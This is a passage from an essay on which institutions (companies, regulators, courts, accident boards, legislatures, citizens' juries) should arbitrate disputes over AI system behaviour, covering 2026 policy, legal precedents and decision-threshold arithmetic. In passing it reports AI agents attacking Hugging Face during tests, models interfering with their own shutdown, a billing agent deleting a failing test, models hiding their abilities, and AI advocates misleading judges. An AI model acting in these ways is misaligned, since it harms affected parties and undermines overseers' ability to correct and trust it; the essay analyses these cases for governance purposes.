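OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

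The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound concern, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent to METR, what their permission covered, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. None of this information is public, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent. It is better evidence that staff who work with outside evaluators take a personal risk when it is unclear what they may share.

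Other reporting suggests that getting a warning to executives may not be enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings reached people who could act on them, and the employees then needed somewhere else to take their concerns.

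California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) offers them a partial route. Since January 2026 it has protected staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Three employees could not have exerted enough pressure by threatening to quit, as 700 did at OpenAI in 2023, so they would have needed a law or an ally with authority.

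### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

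- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it gains unintended access to other systems.
- A second internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

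The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". Under the fourth layer, the company's own directors make the final decision, and in a serious conflict their position would be much like that of OpenAI's board in 2023.

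The administration has since added some pressure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House group called the SI Force has set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Missing the deadline breaks no law, but companies may be reluctant to annoy the administration, which already has a good deal of influence over releases.

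That influence grew quickly during 2026. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The White House also clamped down on advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the underlying framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

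The American government can therefore already overrule an AI company sometimes, but the public cannot see the standard it applies. Hart's players could tell when the scorer had made a mistake because they knew the scoring rule. A company contesting a refusal under an unpublished framework would struggle to show that officials had misapplied it, and a member of the public who thought officials had approved too much would find it even harder.

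### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would establish government power over frontier models in law, but none was law in early December 2026. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
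|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary, who can block a release |
| On what evidence | Checks by independent verification organisations | Checks by independent verification organisations | Tests by government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block | It can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Secretary can issue emergency orders to halt them |
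| Status | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, with no Republican formally on the new version | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors promise civil penalties, due process for companies and emergency authority aimed at models that pose a serious, immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the draft's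 measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

What happens by default when a regulator has not reached a decision could matter as much as its power to block a model. Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model stays off the market until somebody approves it, so delay costs the developer money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework with the opposite default. Developers would have to submit a model to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release, but CAISI could not block it, and they could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The review would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish in time. If a licensing system had too few examiners, a growing queue of valuable products would instead put pressure on officials to approve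 them quickly.

Independent verification organisations may depend on the companies they check, which is the problem Gyges saw in METR. Government evaluators avoid the financial dependence but answer to politicians. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the under secretary in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

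Congress could not fully protect an AI regulator from political pressure by making it independent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts that on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A regulator who blocked a favoured company's model, or refused to block a disfavoured one's, could now be dismissed for it. However, the ruling does make it clearer to voters who is responsible for the regulator's decisions.

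Unless Congress provides otherwise, federal law lets a company harmed by an agency's final decision ask a judge to set it aside, and the judge can suspend the decision in the meantime. Two other recent rulings that Caputo discusses strengthen the company's position. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they would decide for themselves what a phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" means. *SEC v. Jarkesy*, from the same year, moved certain civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to courts with juries, and penalties under the SAFE AI Act might have to be decided there too.

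On technical questions, American courts have more often asked whether an agency's conclusion was plausible than whether it was correct. Suppose a regulator blocked a model because its evaluators thought the model had hidden its abilities, and the company's interpretability team disagreed. A judge would probably ask whether the regulator had considered the contrary evidence and given adequate reasons. If it had done both, the order would stand, even though no one had established whether the model hid its abilities.

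Any of the proposals that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there. The companies are also trying to influence the result. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

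### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission acts through its AI Office.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (a danger on the scale of the whole Union), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover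 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company must still comply during the challenge unless the court suspends the decision.

These powers are much closer to those of a final arbiter than anything in the White House accord. Unlike the MONITOR Act's powers, they do not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to find a problem and act on it. The Commission's reach is limited because the EU AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. A recall order would have little effect on a research model that was never released, like the one OpenAI shut down after the Hugging Face attack. A developer could also respond to an order by leaving Europe and selling the same model elsewhere, though it would give up a very large market.

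### What a court can decide after harm

Courts can settle some disputes about an AI system's behaviour without any special law, once somebody has suffered a loss. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and it did not need to establish why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

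Civil courts can decide on incomplete evidence because they have rules about who loses when the evidence falls short. A claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Evaluators have no such rule. If the billing agent had cost a customer money by deleting the failing test, a judge could rule on the contract and the loss even if the three evaluators still disagreed about the agent's motive.

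But a ruling of this kind decides less than the billing company needs. It binds the parties to the case, and other customers may have to sue separately. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop doing something, but the usual remedy is money, and a rich company can pay it and keep the model running. Many cases end in private settlements. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for that purpose. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

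Some legislators want to make such claims easier. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hugging Face could then bring a claim over an attack like July's without proving that OpenAI intended it, and it would matter much less whether the agents understood what they were doing.

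The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, including AI, and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for them to prove that the product was defective, but they can show that it probably was, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. A developer whose own experts cannot explain what its model did would then probably lose.

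## What the cases share, and which arbiters would suit AI

Under a presumption of defect, a judge knows which side should lose when nobody can explain what an AI system did. Most of the other disputes had no such rule and ended in very different ways.

| What people disputed | Who ended it, and how | How far evidence decided it | Could the losers leave? | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
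| Whether Weber had detected gravitational waves (1970s) | Other physicists, who stopped taking the claim seriously | Mostly | Yes, and Weber kept defending his results | Yes, with new data |
| Why AI models interfered with their own shutdown (2025) | Nobody, though two research groups came to agree on the main cause | Largely on the cause, but not on how worrying it was | Yes | Yes, with new tests |
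| Who had won the Rootclaim bet on COVID-19's origin (2024) | Two judges whom both sides had accepted, by a ruling | It decided the ruling but did not persuade the loser | Yes, but without the money | Not the bet, though the question stayed open |
| Whether The DAO's attacker could keep the ether (2016) | Miners, exchanges and users, by adopting new software | Very little, since everyone agreed on the facts | Yes, with all their coins | Only by another fork |
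| Whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal in time (2025) | Holders of UMA tokens, by a vote | The voters went against it | Yes, but without the money | No |
| Who had won the American presidency (1876–77) | The Electoral Commission, by 8 votes to 7, and the Democrats who let its ruling stand | Very little, since the Commission refused to hear most of it | No | Not before the next election |
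| Whether to remove South Korea's president (2025) | The Constitutional Court, by a unanimous ruling | Mostly | No | No |
| Who should run OpenAI (2023) | Staff and investors, mainly by threatening to leave | Very little, since the board disclosed almost none | Yes, but the directors could not take the company with them | Yes, by a later board |
| What to do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack (2026) | OpenAI, by deactivating it | Apparently a good deal | Not with the model | Yes, while OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy |

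Evidence mattered most in Yoon's removal and Weber's claim. The Korean justices had a standard that people knew from earlier cases, and nearly all physicists agreed that a method is faulty if it finds signals in records made four hours apart. Evidence mattered much less when people disagreed about the standard (The DAO), when the arbiter refused to hear it (the 1877 election dispute), or when the people who had it kept it to themselves (OpenAI's board). Better measurement would not have removed any of these obstacles, and an AI company could face all three however good its tests were.

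Legal authority helped but was not enough. The Constitutional Court and OpenAI's board both had a clear right to dismiss a leader. Yoon could not be president anywhere else, but OpenAI's staff could get around the board's decision by moving to Microsoft.

The cases differ most in what was left afterwards. A fork lets each side carry on under its own answer, so people can later compare the results. After an irreversible harm, a later ruling can assign blame and award money, but it cannot give either side what it wanted. For example, if an AI agent destroys a hospital's only copy of its patient records, the people who wanted to stop the agent lose the records they were trying to protect, and the people who trusted it lose the service it was supposed to improve.

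### Whether an AI system can be forked

A model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who has them can easily copy them. If a developer publishes the weights and later changes the model in a way that some users dislike, those users can keep running the old version or retrain it to their taste. They can do this without permission, though they need computing power and perhaps their own versions of the tools around the model.

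Users of a closed model can't do this. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many people who were attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. But it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could complain or switch to a competitor, but they could not keep running GPT-4o themselves.

Forking suits disputes about a model's tone, its politics or the harmless requests it refuses, because each group mostly lives with its own choice. It works badly for disputes about danger, because someone who keeps a copy of a model that is good at breaking into computers puts other people at risk, whereas the people who stayed with Ethereum Classic mainly risked their own money. If a regulator decides that a model with public weights is too dangerous to use, those who disagree can keep using their copies, and the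 regulator may never find them all.

Copies also make it easier to undo a mistaken restriction. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. An arbiter unsure about a model can therefore order the company to switch it off without destroying it, and allow it back if the evidence improves.

### Why losers accept a ruling

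Losers who cannot leave, or would lose too much by leaving, need some other reason to comply. Buterin's *Proof of Stake*, which includes a 2021 essay on legitimacy, explains their compliance as a form of coordination. He defines an outcome as legitimate within a group if people broadly accept it and act on it, each because they expect the others to. For example, where everyone drives on the left, a driver who prefers the right gains nothing by switching alone.

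Buterin lists six things that can create this expectation. People may think that resistance is hopeless, or they may keep accepting what they accepted before. They may find the outcome fair, respect the process that produced it, like its results, or feel bound because they took part. The Democrats of 1877 had at least two of these reasons, since they had voted for the Commission and had cause to fear the consequences of resisting.

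His main example is Steem, a blockchain that ran a social network. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, which held about 20% of the network's tokens. Users believed the company had promised not to vote with those tokens, and they passed a measure to enforce the promise. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sun then won control by persuading several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote on his side with the millions of tokens they held. Many longtime users copied the ledger to a new network called Hive and left out the tokens used in the takeover, including Sun's. Sun had won under Steem's rules but could not make people stay, a problem OpenAI's directors also had in 2023.

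*Legitimacy and Decentralized Systems* (Windley, 2021) compares such a fork to a war, drawing on Philip Bobbitt's theory that one constitutional order replaces another only through war. The comparison conveys how serious a loss of legitimacy can be. But a war over a state usually leaves one government in charge of the territory, whereas Hive's users got their own network without taking Steem from anyone.

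Buterin acknowledges that his definition also covers a government that people obey out of fear. His definition can explain why a ruling held, but a good arbiter needs more than obedience. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied what else makes people willing to accept decisions. In *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (2007), he says that people judge a procedure mainly by four things: whether they could state their case, whether the decision-maker applied rules neutrally to the facts, whether officials treated them with respect, and whether they trusted the officials' motives.

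Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Among those who had been to court, views about fair procedure and trust accounted for 79% of the variation in willingness to defer to the judge. Adding people's views of the outcome raised the figure only to 82%. Winning or losing made no significant difference once the other factors were taken into account.

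These figures probably overstate the effect of procedure. Tyler's measure of deference included how satisfied people were and how much they liked and respected the official, which overlaps with trust. The survey also cannot show whether people judged the procedure before or after they decided whether to defer, and people who lose may decide afterwards that the procedure was unfair.

Political scientists in Sweden avoided this problem by running 27 experiments in which they varied the procedure (who made a decision, or how) and asked participants whether they accepted the decision. Some participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Others were in school classes given real money that would go either to charity or towards a party. Getting the preferred outcome had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did. It also made people more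 likely to call the procedure fair.

The two sets of findings partly concern different situations. Tyler studied decisions about individuals, while the Swedish experiments were about policies that affect everyone. An order to withdraw a widely used AI model would be both a ruling against one company and a change for millions of users. A fair hearing might help the company accept the order but would probably do less to console users who had lost a tool they relied on.

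The value people place on fair procedure also makes them easier to manipulate, as MacCoun (2005) warns. *Procedural Justice* describes a reform in New Jersey whose designers assumed that litigants cared mostly about money. Significantly more lawsuits went to a hearing after the reform, because people value being heard even when it is slow and expensive. If an AI company gave people a courteous hearing before a panel that never ruled against the company, some of them would still leave satisfied.

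### The default rule and its arithmetic

Hearings take time, and the AI system may be running throughout. The default rule for that period can be set without settling whether the system misbehaved. It requires an estimate of the probability p that the system's behaviour is unacceptable, along with the loss C from restricting an acceptable system and the loss L from letting an unacceptable one continue.

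Continuing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Restricting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Restricting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%. The four evaluators below use these values of C and L but disagree about p.

| Evaluator's estimate of p | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of restricting | Cheaper choice |
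|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 | Continue |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Restrict |
| 20% | 19.8 | 0.8 | Restrict |
| 70% | 69.3 | 0.3 | Restrict |

The size of a disagreement between evaluators matters less than whether the threshold lies between their estimates. The evaluators at 20% and 70% disagree widely about what the system did, but both should restrict it. Those at 0.5% and 5% both think the system is probably fine, but the threshold falls between them, so only the one at 5% should restrict it. If L were only 1, the threshold would be 50%, and the evaluators at 20% and 70% would be the ones who should act differently.

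Courts already reason this way. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the American judge Richard Posner used the same inequality to decide whether to issue a temporary order before trial. He compared the harm to the claimant from wrongly refusing the order with the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it, and weighted each by its probability. Criminal courts weigh the harms the other way round. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than freeing a guilty one, C is 10 and L is 1, and the threshold is 91%. Evidence far too weak to convict a person could therefore be ample reason to pause an AI agent.

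Doctors use a version with a third option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, describes two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test first between them.

Suppose a further test of the AI system catches 90% of unacceptable systems, wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, and is a tenth as burdensome as a mistaken restriction. With C at 1 and L at 99, testing first and acting on the result has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 0.2% and 7.4%. The evaluators at 0.5% and 5% can then agree, because both should want the test. Those at 20% and 70% should restrict the system immediately. The calculation assumes that the test is quick and that its error rates are known, but nobody knows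 the error rates of tests of a model's motives.

The formula is least useful for the greatest dangers. If L is a million times C, the threshold for p is about one in a million, and no evaluator can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in ten thousand. The answer depends almost entirely on how people imagine the catastrophe. For such dangers, it is easier to apply a rule about what a model can do, such as a ban on releasing any model that can design a new pathogen, than to estimate p.

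### Who should choose C and L

An evaluator can estimate p, but choosing C and L means deciding whose losses count and how much. The company and its customers can decide this in a contract if they are the only people at risk. For example, the billing company could agree to suspend an agent's right to delete files whenever an evaluator puts the probability of cheating above 5%. Suspending one ability also costs much less than withdrawing the whole agent, so C is smaller and the company can act on weaker evidence.

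Most serious disputes involve outsiders, and a company that set the costs by itself would tend to leave out the harm to them. Suppose the company would bear the whole cost of a mistaken restriction but only 4 of the 99 units of harm from a dangerous system. Its threshold would then be 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. It could honestly estimate p at 15% and carry on, although the public's threshold is 1%. A regulator may make the opposite mistake. If the public would blame officials for a disaster but not for a useful product that never appeared, those officials have reason to treat C as almost nothing.

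The choice should therefore belong to a body that answers to both the people who want the system and the people it might hurt. For risks to the general public, that is normally a legislature, which can set the costs itself or set limits within which an agency chooses them. Abiri supports this with a principle he calls integration, under which the rules for AI should come from institutions whose authority a community already recognises. He adds that people should get reasons they can understand.

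Whoever chooses L should do so in advance, as with the rule for combining verdicts. Someone who already knows that p is 5% could choose L to get the outcome they want, because an L of 99 will stop the system and an L of 9 will not.

### AI systems that persuade their judges

An arbiter's estimate of p depends partly on what others say, and one of the parties may be an AI system defending itself or a model of the same family. Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people, mostly members of the public recruited online.

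In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), 1,242 people took part in a quiz. Each quiz taker chatted with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 60% when it was human. When that answer was wrong, they chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human.

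In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, then compared people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and better instructions increased effectiveness by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Rewarding an AI advocate for winning might therefore be enough to make it misleading, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to invent quotations.

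A real arbiter would have advantages these participants lacked, including more time, access to the records and an opponent to point out errors. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who heard both sides abandoned correct answers much less often than those who heard only one. But the models in all of these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026. An arbiter may also encounter an AI system's influence indirectly, as METR's investigators did when their AI analyst understated an agent's deception.

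A default rule can limit the damage. An arbiter who starts with a 20% probability that the system misbehaved puts the odds at one to four. If the rule restricts the system whenever that probability is above 1%, an advocate has to cut the odds by a factor of about 25 to keep the system running. With a threshold of 10%, the factor is just over two. But a low threshold also means that a competitor's AI could get a harmless system restricted by slightly raising a small doubt. It would also help if arbiters worked from a written record, let each side answer the other, and used AI readers from a company with no stake in the case.

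### Companies and expert agencies

An arbiter for AI needs to understand the evidence, be independent of the parties, act before the harm occurs, enforce its decisions and answer to someone for its mistakes. The company that made the system is best placed to understand the evidence, act before harm and enforce decisions, because it has the records, its engineers know the model, and it can switch the model off within minutes. OpenAI could deactivate the main model in the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a regulator or a court.

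The objection to letting the company decide is that it would be judging itself, usually while competitors are trying to overtake it. This objection is much stronger when the company decides to continue than when it decides to stop. A company that withdraws a profitable model acts against its immediate interest, so outsiders have less reason to suspect the decision. The company could sensibly have the final say on stopping a model in an emergency but not on restarting it.

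An expert agency can hire specialists, demand records and fine a company that refuses. It deals with many companies, so it can learn from one company's accident before another repeats it. But agencies can become too close to the industries they supervise, and they can act too late even when they have good evidence. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft's software. The regulator expected a fix within months and let the planes keep flying. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

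China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, Europe's followed a day later, and the American regulator a day after that. None of them yet knew exactly why the second plane had crashed, but the probability of a shared fault was too high to ignore. The aircraft did not carry passengers in the United States again for about 20 months. Having several regulators gave passengers some protection from the mistake of one. European and American authorities could protect each other's citizens from a dangerous AI model in the same way, as long as nobody had published its weights.

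### Accident boards and courts

Some readers of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack wanted AI companies to face something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. The board has the legal power to demand evidence. A manufacturer's engineers help it collect the facts, but the board writes the analysis itself. It looks for the probable cause and recommends changes. Courts cannot use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

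An accident board is the strongest candidate for finding out what happened. It is separate from the regulator, so it can criticise it. A board with these powers could have examined what METR's agreed terms excluded, including OpenAI's safeguards. But an accident board starts work only after something has gone wrong, often takes a year or more, and cannot ground an aircraft. It would also find it harder to establish an AI model's motives than to identify a cracked part. Its independence is also uncertain. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the transportation board's vice-chairman.

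A court can turn findings into orders a company must obey. Judges hear both sides and give reasons, and their legal errors can be appealed, so courts have most of the qualities Tyler found people value. A judge can restrict a system temporarily, as Posner's formula allows, but only after someone with a legal claim brings a case. Few judges could assess an interpretability study without help, and the experts who explain it usually work for one of the parties. Courts are therefore better at checking whether another body followed its own rules than at deciding on their own whether a model is safe.

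### Legislatures and citizens' juries

A legislature has the best claim to choose C and L, because voters can remove its members. But it is a poor judge of individual systems, because few members have the expertise or the time, and their votes tend to follow party lines, as the Electoral Commission's did. It also depends on the executive to enforce its laws. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump postponed enforcing it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

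A citizens' jury is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a decision. Its members have no election to win or shares to protect, and they resemble the people who would suffer if an AI system went wrong. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent several months on the country's abortion law. In 2017, 64% of its members supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. The following year, 66% of voters backed removing the constitutional ban. The assembly's non-binding vote had been a good guide to public opinion on a subject that politicians had avoided for decades.

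The usual objections are that citizens lack expertise and that the process is small or slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The paper also describes political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", his argument that democratic procedures struggle to combine wide participation, careful discussion and equal influence. A small jury provides careful discussion and equal influence but leaves nearly everyone out.

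Tessler and colleagues hope that AI can ease this problem. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, reads a group's opinions and drafts possible statements of common ground. It predicts how each member would rank them, runs a simulated election, and returns the winner for criticism and revision. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and were less divided afterwards. A round on one question took about 15 minutes. That would be useful in a discussion about kidney allocation. In a hearing about one of Google's own models, however, a Google system would be drafting the jury's conclusions. Even a neutral mediator can shift the balance between majority and minority views. The Habermas Machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight once participants had added their criticisms.

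Juries are therefore better suited to advising on C and L than to deciding whether a particular agent meant to deceive someone. For C and L, a wide range of values is an advantage and a few months' delay does little harm.

### The last judge

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered an arbiter for a much more extreme situation. He imagined an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on it. Before irrevocably starting it, the programmers might appoint a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome. The judge could only let the AI proceed or stop it.

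The main advantage of this design is that it gives the judge little power. Someone who can only say yes or no cannot redesign the future to suit themselves or bargain for a share of it. The judge also uses the veto before the irreversible step, when it is still possible to stop and try again, whereas most of the other arbiters would act during or after the harm.

Yudkowsky himself had serious doubts about using a last judge. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned ending slavery if it led there. A last judge could likewise reject a good future because it looked shocking. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not answer every such dilemma correctly, and said the role would be difficult to set up safely. He thought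 a good theory of AI safety might eventually determine whether the programmers needed a last judge at all.

Adding judges does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad outcomes. A single judge lets through 10% of the bad outcomes and blocks 10% of the good ones. Three independent judges who each have a veto let through only 0.1% of the bad outcomes but block about 27% of the good ones. Someone must again set C and L to choose between the two arrangements. An AI that can predict humanity's wishes could also predict which arguments would persuade the judge, and the judge would see only the future that the AI chose to show.

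Somebody also has to appoint the judge. One later suggestion in an online discussion was to give a veto to the extrapolated wishes of donors to Yudkowsky's institute, weighted by the share of income each had given. Their donations showed commitment, but nobody else had agreed to let the donors decide.

### Dividing the decision

The candidates have different strengths, so it makes more sense to divide the work among them than to choose one. A company should be able to stop its own system at once, and an agency should be able to make the company stop it. The legislature should decide how to weigh the harms that determine when a restriction is justified, perhaps with a citizens' jury's advice. After a serious incident, an accident board should find out what happened and publish its findings. The agency should then decide whether the system may run again, and a court should make the final decision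 on whether the agency followed the law.

In this arrangement the court is the final arbiter of a particular case, but it does not decide whether the model is safe. A legislature that disliked the result could change the rule for later cases. The main drawback is that the bodies may contradict one another or wait for one another to act, which is dangerous if a system keeps running in the meantime. The default rule therefore has to apply as soon as somebody raises a credible complaint, even if no agency has opened a case.

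Aviation has worked in roughly this way for decades and has become very safe, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can misjudge the interim decision even when everyone knows who is responsible for it. The arrangement would be harder to apply to AI, because software changes faster than aircraft and a court order cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency would therefore have to make its decision before a model's weights are published.

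The billing company needs much less than this. Its contract could name an arbitrator, set the threshold, and suspend the agent's right to delete files until the arbitrator has ruled. If the customer thinks the ruling is wrong, it can move its billing records to another supplier.
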